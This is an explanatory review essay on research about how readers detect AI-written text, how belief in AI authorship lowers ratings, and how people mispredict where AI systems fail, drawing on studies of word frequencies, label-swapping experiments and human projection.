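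Without that writer, the warned group's share falls to 52.1%. If about 1,800 comparisons remain, a result at least that far from 50% would occur by chance about 7% of the time. This calculation treats every verdict as independent, but the judges were all choosing among the same few texts. So the evidence for an unmeasured cue is weak, and Tabach didn't ask judges for their reasons.

The experiment is more useful for showing how attribution becomes unclear when most writers use AI. Many of the pairs contained no text that a person had written unaided, and in those cases the judges' answers depended on their idea of what human writing looks like.

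### What models really overuse

Popular beliefs about AI style have some basis. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) analysed 1.8 million engineering articles from 2015 to 2025, tracking 31 words associated with AI, including "delve", "intricate", "crucial" and "underscore". Cokyasar extended the words' earlier trends past the release of ChatGPT to estimate how common they would otherwise have been. In abstracts, these words appeared 82% more often than projected. Four other formal words, including "moreover" and "holistic", appeared 16% less often than projected, so a general shift to formal language can't easily explain the rise.

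The em dash has also become more common. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, searched for it in the discussion sections of 69,632 papers on medRxiv, where medical researchers post papers before peer review. About 4% of the 2022 papers had at least one, compared with 8% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that em dash use has risen in US congressional press releases too.

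Both trends fit the spread of AI writing tools, but neither study can prove that AI caused them. Studies that compare model output with human writing give more direct evidence, and they show that the em dash isn't typical of AI in general. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) compared essays that 12 models wrote on everyday topics with eight published essays by people. The table shows some of the results.

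| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 |
| Human essays, on average | 3.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 |

The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so at least one used em dashes more often than any model did on average. Meta's Llama models used none. Freeburg suggests that the habit comes from Markdown, which formats text with symbols such as dashes and asterisks and is common in training data, and that each company's later training strengthens or suppresses it.

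"Not X but Y" is a more recent addition to the popular list of cues. In *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*, Rodriguez Louro (August 2026) named it as part of AI's house style, along with "quietly" and "genuinely". She noted that nobody had studied "genuinely" rigorously.

Contrastive phrasing has become more common, but other forms have increased more than the well-known "not X but Y". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) compared papers on language technology from 2019 and 2026. "Not X but Y" increased modestly, from 0.097 to 0.126 uses per 1,000 words. "Rather than", which is so ordinary that readers may not notice it, increased from 0.134 to 0.993. "X, not Y" increased about fourfold, and by more after the researchers allowed for errors in the automatic count.

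The same contrast can also be justified or pointless. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined a similar construction in Mandarin and found that models used it more often than human writers did. Human writers had a good reason for it in 63.6% of cases and models in 45.9%, though the human figure rests on only 33 examples. It is therefore better to ask whether the writer had any reason to reject the alternative, which a reader can judge only by following the argument.

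Other differences are harder to spot without counting. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that researchers there found models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. In fiction, some differences are in the plot. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a study of more than 50,000 AI-generated stories, which found that they over-explain their themes and favour tidy, single-thread plots.

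### From a million texts to one

A small change in how often a cue appears is easy to detect across a million articles but may be weak evidence about any one of them. In 2025, the 31 words in Cokyasar's study appeared 55.4 times per 10,000 words of abstract, compared with 27.0 projected from the earlier trend. A 250-word abstract would contain about 1.4 of them on average, instead of the projected 0.7. If the words were scattered at random, at least one would appear in about 75% of abstracts at the 2025 rate and in about half at the projected rate. Someone who treats a single "crucial" or "significant" as a sign of AI will wrongly suspect many people.

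The strength of an em dash as evidence of AI use depends on who would otherwise have written the text. Among the 2025 medRxiv papers, Czuma found an em dash in the discussion section of 32.1% of those whose authors declared AI use and 19.9% of the rest. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds of declared AI use by about 1.6, the ratio of those two rates. A reader who put the chance at 50% before seeing the em dash should raise it to about 62%.

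This probably understates how useful the cue is, because many authors use AI without declaring it. If authors who don't use AI still wrote as they did in 2022, when 4% of papers had an em dash, the ratio would be about 8, and a reader who thought AI use was 50% likely should raise that to 89%. The true ratio may lie between these two estimates. An em dash in a magazine essay would be almost no evidence of AI use, because professional writers use them so often. The absence of em dashes doesn't show that an author avoided AI either, because about two-thirds of the papers with declared AI use had none in the discussion.

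Several cues together are better evidence than one. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" across biomedical papers rose from 0.032 in 2022 to 0.449 in 2024. In 2022, a paper containing one of these words was hardly more likely than other papers to contain the other. By 2024 the two tended to appear together, as they would if a chatbot had supplied both. Readers still shouldn't count them as two independent clues, because a paper that contains one is more likely to contain the other, whoever wrote it.

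### How cues expire

"Delve" was once the word best known as a sign of AI writing, but it has become a poor guide. In papers from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, its frequency rose from 0.07 to 0.64 per 10,000 words in 2024, then fell back to 0.06 in 2026 (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*).

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) reports that "delve" and "intricate" started to decline in the abstracts of scientific papers after March and April 2024, about when researchers publicly identified them as ChatGPT words. Writers may have caused part of this decline by no longer using the words or by editing them out of AI drafts.

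Em dash use also changes as companies update their models. In Freeburg's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used about seven times as many em dashes as GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model tested. Users can also change how a model writes. When Freeburg told Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 not to use em dashes, they used none, though GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words.

A cue can also become less useful because people adopt it. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research finding that words ChatGPT overuses, including "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in conversational podcasts after ChatGPT's release. Few people read out a chatbot's text in spontaneous conversation, so speakers may have picked up the words from AI writing, although ordinary language change is hard to rule out.

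Readers who treat a writing habit as a sign of AI miss AI text when models drop the habit, and they mistake more human writing for AI text when people pick it up.

Cues fade at different rates, and some persist even after becoming widely known. According to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), "delve" became less common in 2025 while "underscore" was still increasing. The em dash also persisted in Czuma's sample of medRxiv papers, appearing in 20.9% of discussion sections in the first four months of 2026.

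Newer models also introduce new cues. Zamaraeva and colleagues had OpenAI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers. GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, slightly less than the original authors, while the much newer GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times. A reader who learned to recognise AI text from GPT-4o would have had no reason to watch for that phrase.

Evaluators may help create these habits. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that raters and reward models, which predict what raters will like, tended to favour answers with "rather than". They suspect that the phrase sounds careful in a single answer, and that raters who see one answer at a time never notice how tiresome it becomes over a whole paper. However, the phrase didn't become more common over successive training stages in Tülu, an open model they examined, so the explanation remains a conjecture about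 commercial models whose training outsiders can't inspect.

Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University ran a small imitation of RLHF in which people chose between pairs of texts. Participants generally preferred texts with words that AI overuses, but tended not to prefer those with "delve" or "nuanced", possibly because these words were already notorious. If so, a folk theory about AI style had begun to influence the kind of judgment used to train models.

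## How does believing that a text is AI-written change its rating?

If people rate AI-written texts lower than human-written ones, the AI-written texts may just be worse. To measure attribution bias, researchers have to change what readers believe about a text without changing the text. The simplest way is to give everyone the same passage and tell a random half that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did. Any consistent difference in the ratings must then come from the label.

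In a fuller design, readers choose between a human text and an AI text. Some readers see no labels, some see true labels, and some see swapped labels, with the AI text marked as human and the human text as AI. Readers who judged only the writing would choose the AI text equally often in all three conditions, so the difference in how often it is chosen under swapped and true labels measures the bias.

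### One bus ride in thirty styles

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) applied the three conditions to *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of his versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style, such as "Cockney" or "Science Fiction". Thirteen language models did the same task.

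Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had already used the design for tasks closer to paid raters' work. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, chose the more readable of two paragraphs, the better of two news summaries or the stronger of two arguments. The AI texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model, all long out of date. The table shows how often each group chose the AI text.

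| Who judged what | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Gap (swapped minus true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| People, readable paragraphs | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| People, news summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| People, arguments | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

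The gap is about twice as large as the bias would be in practice, because it adds the AI text's loss under a true label to its gain under a false one. GPT-4's literary passages scored 7.5 points lower with true labels than with no labels, which was still enough to turn a small lead over Queneau into a rough tie.

It isn't clear why the bias was so much larger among the Mechanical Turk workers. The tasks differed, and a worker in a hurry may find a label quicker to use than a careful comparison. A famous author's name doesn't explain the larger bias, because the workers' labels said only "Human Generated" or "AI Generated". The labels in the literary experiment named Queneau, which may have added to the bias there. Haverals and Martin also tested plainer labels and "an award-winning AI" and found a similar bias, but they ran those checks only on the language models.

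### Praise and blame for the same words

The people in the literary experiment only made choices, but the models also gave reasons, which often changed with the label. With true labels, Mistral Medium 3 dismissed GPT-4's Cockney passage as "standard English with occasional slang". When the passage was labelled as human-written, the same model called it "more natural and less forced".

In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin used 14 models as both writers and judges. They collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which a model judged the same two passages twice, once with the true labels and once with the labels swapped. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When it discussed rule-following both times, that argument switched to supporting the other passage in 30.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% for arguments about clarity. For every kind of argument, at least 85% of the switches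 favoured whichever passage was labelled as human-written.

The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may be rationalisations, and nobody knows whether people's reasons would change in the same way.

People behaved differently from the models on one exercise, which was to write a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Queneau's translator kept to the rule and GPT-4 broke it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it had its true label and 64% when it was labelled as human-written. Among people, 12 of 31 chose it with the true label and 6 of 33 with the false one. That fall could be chance with so few people, but most of them preferred the correct text with either label. This suggests that labels influence people less when they can check the answer, though it is only one exercise out of 30.

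### How reliable is the penalty?

The largest body of evidence is on creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, in which readers gave a text lower ratings when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried several ways to reduce the penalty, including humanising the AI and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none worked reliably. They finished collecting data in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

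Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for naming Claude as the author. They gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no author line. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author line. This doesn't really contradict the larger project, because the experiment was too small to detect a fall of 6.2% from 4.72, or about 0.3 points.

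The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They estimated that the supposed human author had spent 148 minutes on it and that Claude had spent six. Readers who imagined more effort also enjoyed the story more. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was labeled as Claude's, while AI enthusiasts showed little or no such reluctance.

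*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that disclosing AI help lowered the ratings of essays and stories, and often made raters disagree more about the same text. Developers who average the scores of several raters can miss this disagreement.

### Suspicion first, or dislike first?

Outside experiments, readers rarely see a label saying whether AI wrote a text, so they have to guess. People tend to like texts they think a human wrote, as in Ferstler and colleagues' translation study, but it is hard to know whether suspecting AI makes them dislike a text or disliking it makes them suspect AI.

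In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues cut existing Czech poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza. Then 126 Czech speakers each read 16 stanzas, some by the poets and some by the model, guessed who had written each one and rated it. They guessed right 45.8% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated their liking at 2.3 on average for stanzas they thought a human wrote and 1.0 for those they thought AI wrote. But the stanzas AI actually wrote averaged 2.0, compared with 1.4 for the poets' stanzas.

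Marklová and colleagues sometimes write as if readers had penalised stanzas they suspected were AI-written, but acknowledge that their data can't show whether the suspicion or the low rating came first. The order is also unclear in *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research abstracts. Participants found abstracts more engaging and concise when they believed a person had written them, but the researchers note that participants may have inferred the author from those qualities. Participants' trust in the abstracts did not clearly vary with who they thought the author was.

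Some readers seem to be disappointed by a text first and then suspect that AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), an analysis of marketplace reviews, quotes a buyer of a computer security guide: "Vague and useless. Written by a chatbot?" Reviewers who suspected AI were also more likely to complain of shallow content. A formulaic book by a human could attract the same accusation. But reviewers may not write down their thoughts in the order they had them.

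Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, examined the link with far more people, though mostly with pictures. They analysed an online quiz in which readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named their favourite. The 9,152 people in the analysis thought a human had made their favourite 76.6% of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The gap was 22.1 points after adjusting for how human each picture looked to everyone and how readily each person answered "human". It was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones. Liking a picture was a poor sign that a human had made it, because AI had made 52% of the pictures in the quiz and 55.6% of the favourites.

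The people taking the quiz could have picked their favourite from the pictures they had already judged human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an older poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. On a seven-point scale, people rated the poems they then called human 0.89 points higher than the ones they called AI. Beliefs about authorship could still have influenced these ratings, because the consent form had mentioned authorship and a reader may begin to suspect AI in the first line.

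Other participants in the poetry experiment were told the supposed author in advance. Those told that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than those told that an AI program had. Because the researchers assigned these labels at random, belief must have caused the difference. Readers are usually less certain of a guess than of a label, so if belief were the only cause of the 0.89-point gap for guesses, that gap should be smaller than the one for labels. The two are about the same size, which suggests that some readers also inferred a human author from their own enjoyment. The evidence for this is weak, since some participants may not have believed the labels, and the difference between the two gaps is well within the margin of error.

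People's opinions of AI art also point to both causes. The favourite gap in the picture quiz was 24.8 points among those who disliked AI art most and 16.6 among those who liked it most. Dislike of AI can explain why the first gap is larger, but it can't easily explain why enthusiasts showed a gap at all. A third factor could be involved, since a picture that seems to express an intention may be both more enjoyable and more human-looking.

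### Telling the two causes apart

Randomly labeling the same text as AI-written or human-written can show that readers' beliefs about who wrote it change their ratings, but not whether disliking a text makes readers suspect that AI wrote it. Changing whether readers rate the text or guess its author first can't show this either, because they might form both judgments together or keep their second answer consistent with their first.

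Researchers can also test the effect of belief by revealing the source after a first reading. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader thought a text was well written until learning of the AI's part in it, and then felt that "it lacked a soul, so I lowered my evaluation". Because this reader liked the text before the disclosure, dislike can't have prompted the belief that AI was involved. But a reader who has just been told this may also think that the researchers expect a lower score.

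To test whether enjoying a text also affects who people think wrote it, researchers would have to change how much people enjoy the text without changing any clues to its source, then ask who wrote it. Chen and colleagues propose reminding some readers of an irrelevant reason for their good mood. If people treat pleasure as evidence of a human author, the reminder should weaken the link between enjoying a text and attributing it to a human. Researchers could run an equivalent test with evaluators by planting a factual error in one of two otherwise identical answers and checking whether more of them call that answer AI-written.

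### When nobody mentions AI

A belief about AI can affect a rating only if it comes to mind. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a job application. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers told one group that Alex had written the email alone, a second that Alex had used a chatbot for all of it, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about AI.

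Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, which the researchers combined into a score with an average near zero.

| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |

The penalty for known AI use was very large, at 1.69 standard deviations. Yet people who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as favourably as those who knew that Alex had written the email. Even the group that heard it could be either showed only mild suspicion. Zhu and Molnar estimated how much by assuming that an uncertain reader's impression is an average of the two certain ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The implied probability of AI is then

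(0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.19 to 0.20.

This is low, given that 46% of participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

The version published in 2026 adds a second experiment with 654 people, bringing the total to about 1,300. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that the second experiment replicated the first with text messages, a social media post and a dating profile. The penalty seemed to arise because people believed that the sender had made less effort and that the message reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. Molnar wrote in The Conversation that heavy users of AI penalised its use slightly less when they knew about it, but were no more suspicious than others when they didn't.

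These experiments measured opinions of the sender, which may fall much further than opinions of the text. Someone can find a chatbot's apology insulting and still think it is well written.

### Raters who know and raters who guess

Most people who rate chatbot answers know that an AI wrote all of them. Zhu and Molnar's way of averaging impressions can be adapted to this case, though doing so is an inference from studies of other kinds of judgment. Suppose that a rater's score for an answer is its quality minus a penalty, multiplied by how likely she thinks it is that an AI wrote it. The difference between her scores for answers A and B is then

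(quality of A − quality of B) − penalty × (suspicion of A − suspicion of B).

If she knows that an AI wrote both answers, her suspicion is 1 for each, so the second term is zero. The penalty then couldn't change which answer she prefers, but it could still lower both scores, which would matter if a model had to reach a fixed score before release.

Believing that a text is AI-written can affect a comparison when some of the answers are human, for example when a company compares its model with human experts. Suppose that two answers are equally good, and the rater thinks the first is 70% likely to be AI-written and the second 20%. With the 0.81-point penalty from the poetry experiment, the first would score about 0.4 points lower. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect directly for labelled answers and found that AI texts did about 15 points worse when they were correctly labelled. For unlabelled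 answers, they found only that workers' guesses and preferences were linked, which again doesn't show which influenced the other.

However, people don't always prefer the text that seems more human. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), people compared real answers from question-and-answer sites with AI answers that a program had revised to remove excessive explanation. They preferred the AI answers in 67.4% of comparisons, even though they more often judged the real ones to be human-written. The revised answers' other qualities therefore outweighed any penalty for seeming AI-written.

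A harder case is when a rater compares two AI answers and one sounds more like AI. She knows that both are AI-written, so attribution bias in the strict sense shouldn't affect her choice. But she may have learned to dislike the style, and mark down an answer for a word like "delve". There appears to be no direct test that separates this dislike from a belief about the source. Hiding the source wouldn't prevent the dislike, and if human answers were mixed in, raters could still guess which ones were AI-written.

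If raters favour whatever seems human, RLHF could teach models to sound human whether or not their answers improve, as Zhu and colleagues warn. It is less certain that the bias makes raters reject correct answers, because these experiments mostly measured preference. The lipogram task came closest to having a right answer. The bias may not be smaller for factual questions, even though effort and sincerity should matter less there than in a thank-you note. Sincerity hardly matters in a news summary either, yet summaries produced the largest gap.

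## How do people expect AI systems to fail?

A rater who knows that an AI wrote every answer still has to decide which ones to check, and she will probably check those where she expects mistakes. Most people have far more experience with human mistakes than with AI mistakes. Someone who can pass a business-school exam can nearly always count the letters in a word, but ChatGPT has passed such an exam and has also miscounted the "r"s in "strawberry".

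Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, study human projection, in which people expect an AI to struggle where a person would. They describe it with a simple mathematical model and test it with maths problems and a parenting chatbot.

### Why an easy mistake counts for more

The model starts from how people judge one another. An observer believes that a solver's chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. Nearly everyone gets easy problems right, so she takes a failure on one as strong evidence of low ability. She also takes a success on a hard problem as strong evidence of high ability. Test designers use models of this kind to score students.

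In an invented example, an observer thinks a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong solvers get 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, and weak solvers get 90% and 20%. The table shows how a single result should change her belief about the solver.

| Result she sees | How often a strong solver gets it | How often a weak solver gets it | New probability that the solver is strong |
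|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Solves an easy problem | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 20% | 75% |

When the solver is an AI, the observer knows how hard the task is for people but not how hard it is for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that her estimate is a mixture:

believed difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

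Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If an AI fails easy and hard problems equally often, failing an easy problem is no worse a sign than failing a hard one, but an observer with a λ near 1 will treat it as much worse.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. Someone who knows little about AI has to base her expectations on something, and what she knows about people will help if the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the AI.

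### What people expected of ChatGPT

For the maths experiment, the researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test for schoolchildren. They measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

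Next, 222 participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved particular problems, and 911 others did the same for ChatGPT. Participants tried each problem themselves first, and accurate estimates raised their expected bonus. For each extra percentage point of people who failed a problem, estimates fell by about 0.65 points for a human solver and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate fell by about 0.1 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

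On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was almost exactly right. But they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, giving it about a 90% chance on the easiest and 65% on the hardest.

The slope for ChatGPT could be smaller even if people project fully, because they may also believe that machines are better at maths. Dreyfuss and Raux checked this by looking only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about human solvers, and found a slope of −0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT. The check is rough, because anyone who always answers near 100% will have a shallow slope whatever they think about difficulty.

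The researchers also told participants whether ChatGPT had solved one problem, then asked them to reconsider their estimate for a second, which was always hard. A success on a hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered it by only about five points more than a failure on a hard one.

Someone with these expectations who checked ChatGPT's answers would concentrate on the hard problems. Suppose she has 100 easy and 100 hard answers, with 20 mistakes in each group, and time to check only half. If she checked all the hard ones, she would find 20 of the 40 mistakes, the same number she would expect to find by checking 100 answers at random. This is an inference, since the participants made predictions and did not check answers. A real evaluator might also notice a mistake on an easy problem at a glance.

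### One ability for everything

The observer in the model represents a solver's ability as a single number that affects its performance on every task. People seem to think of AI in roughly this way, more than they do other people.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners in each topic.

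Workers who received no feedback expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and a human partner by 0.8. Feedback on the partner's real scores reduced this difference, but after 16 sets workers still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

Workers also expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others. Their estimates were much more strongly correlated across topics for AI partners than for human partners, although the real correlations were similar for both. When workers saw that a weak AI partner had done worse than they expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics. Their estimates for maths and video games had already been too low, so lowering them further made them less accurate.

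The workers did notice some strengths and weaknesses, though they saw the AI's abilities as closely linked. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than one with a single ability. The experiment took place in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, so the workers may have had little experience with chatbots.

Dreyfuss and Raux show how believing in a single ability can affect decisions about when to use an AI. Suppose an AI is better than people at hard tasks and worse at easy ones. The best policy is to give it only the hard tasks. But a manager who projects fully will see it beat people on hard tasks, conclude that it has more ability, and expect it to win on easy tasks too. In their model, such a manager settles on using the AI for both kinds of task or for neither.

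In one experiment, participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants saw whether each choice had succeeded, then made a final decision for ten more problems of each kind.

One group of 59 participants dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. In the final decision, 34% of them gave Morgan every problem. The other group of 58 dealt with the same AI as a nameless "black box", and 15% gave it every problem. The best choice was to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group did.

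The difference in over-adoption is about 11 people, but an earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box. However, participants in that sample did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled each problem "grade school" or "high school" for the second sample.

The black box also made participants expect less of the AI in general, which explains part of the effect but apparently not all. The link to projection is indirect, because the researchers changed the AI's appearance and not the belief itself. But the link fits another result: participants' expectations for easy and hard problems were more strongly correlated with each other for Morgan than for the black box, and by the end of the black-box version they were uncorrelated.

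Over-adoption also reduced performance only slightly here. On average, the best choice would solve 14.4 of the last 20 problems, and giving everything to the AI would solve 13.2. A participant could easily miss this difference after 60 trials, even without projecting.

### How a better model can do worse in use

Most benchmarks give every model the same questions, but in practice people choose what to ask based on what they think the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Their term "human generalization function" describes how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will get another right.

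They define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)), summed over all questions x.

Here f is the model and f(x) is its answer to question x. t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and h(x | f) is the share of people's questions to the model that are x. A benchmark replaces h with the same fixed shares for all models. A model can therefore improve on every benchmark and still do worse in practice if the improvement leads people to ask it things it can't answer.

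Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The table adds invented numbers, with 100 questions of each kind.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 right | 0 right |
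| Multivariable calculus | 0 right | 100 right |
| Score on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| What the user decides to ask | Arithmetic only | All 300 questions |
| Performance in use | 100% | 67% |

Model A can do only arithmetic, and its user has correctly concluded this. Model B gets everything right that Model A does, and it also solves some advanced problems. Its user has seen it do so and reasonably assumes that it can solve simpler problems, as a person could.

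Model B still gives its user 200 right answers instead of 100, along with 100 more wrong ones. She is worse off overall only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps. The trade may be a good one for brainstorming, but it probably isn't for medical advice.

To study how people generalise from a language model's answer on one question to its performance on another, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

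For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. This seems to conflict with Kelly and colleagues' finding that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together. But one answer is much weaker evidence than a score on 12 questions, and the benchmark questions covered a wider range of subjects than the trivia. Someone may reasonably learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from its answer about a television sitcom.

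When people did generalise, they sometimes made errors that fit projection. A participant who saw Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answer an economics question about income and saving became more confident that it could do a short arithmetic problem, but it got the problem wrong. The same model correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on a nearly identical question.

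Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models, all now several generations old, to see how well people's beliefs matched what each could do. They trained a small language model on the survey to predict people's beliefs, rather than asking people about each model, and scored the predictions against the models' real answers. A model scores higher when people are predicted to be confident in its right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones, and wrong answers count more for cautious users.

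GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right. It had the worst score, 0.379, for a user who requires 99% confidence, while Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

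The second result is weaker than it sounds because, at the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. The two scores mean roughly that people would have given GPT-4 a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca a 61% chance on the questions Alpaca got wrong. The score also doesn't reflect how many questions each model gets wrong.

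If GPT-4 failed 200 of 1,000 questions and Alpaca failed 600, a user who relied on wrong answers in proportion to those beliefs would accept 124 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 366 from Alpaca. A better model can do worse in use, as the calculus example shows, but the comparison of real models is not evidence that GPT-4 did worse than Alpaca.

### Do odd mistakes cost more trust?

An AI system can look incompetent by failing an easy task or by making a mistake that no sensible person would make. Dreyfuss and Raux tested the second case with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a collection of answers that people have checked, so its typical error is to give a good answer to a question the user didn't ask.

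A parent asked which brand of car seat to buy. One reply explained where in the car to install the seat, and another discussed the best brand of baby food. Neither reply helped, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges like this one. The two replies in each pair answered the same question, and a separate group of parents rated them about equally useless. Those parents thought a reasonable human would be more likely to misunderstand the question the way one reply did than the way the other did. Then 905 parents and expectant parents each saw three useful replies followed by two useless ones, which contained either the more reasonable mistakes or the less reasonable ones.

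Both groups lost confidence in the chatbot Dewey after seeing its mistakes. Expected accuracy fell 80% more, and trust 75% more, in the group that saw the less reasonable mistakes. At the end, 39% of that group chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Few people in either group used Dewey over the next three weeks, about six (1.3%) of those who saw the less reasonable mistakes and about 15 (3.3%) of the others.

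Both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. Most of its answers were useful, and a rating based on one bizarre reply would have been too low.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) found a similar pattern in a task closer to an evaluator's work. In the first experiment, 33 participants rated a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight every person near a railway track. They gave it 95.0 out of 100 when it found everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain view.

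The participants' expectations also went beyond the AI's task. Müller had told them that the system only had to detect people and couldn't judge danger. They still rated it 36.3 for missing a hard-to-see person on the track close to the train, and 81.9 for missing one far away and off the track. These ratings therefore measure more than how well the system detects people, though a safety auditor might have good reason to worry more about the first case.

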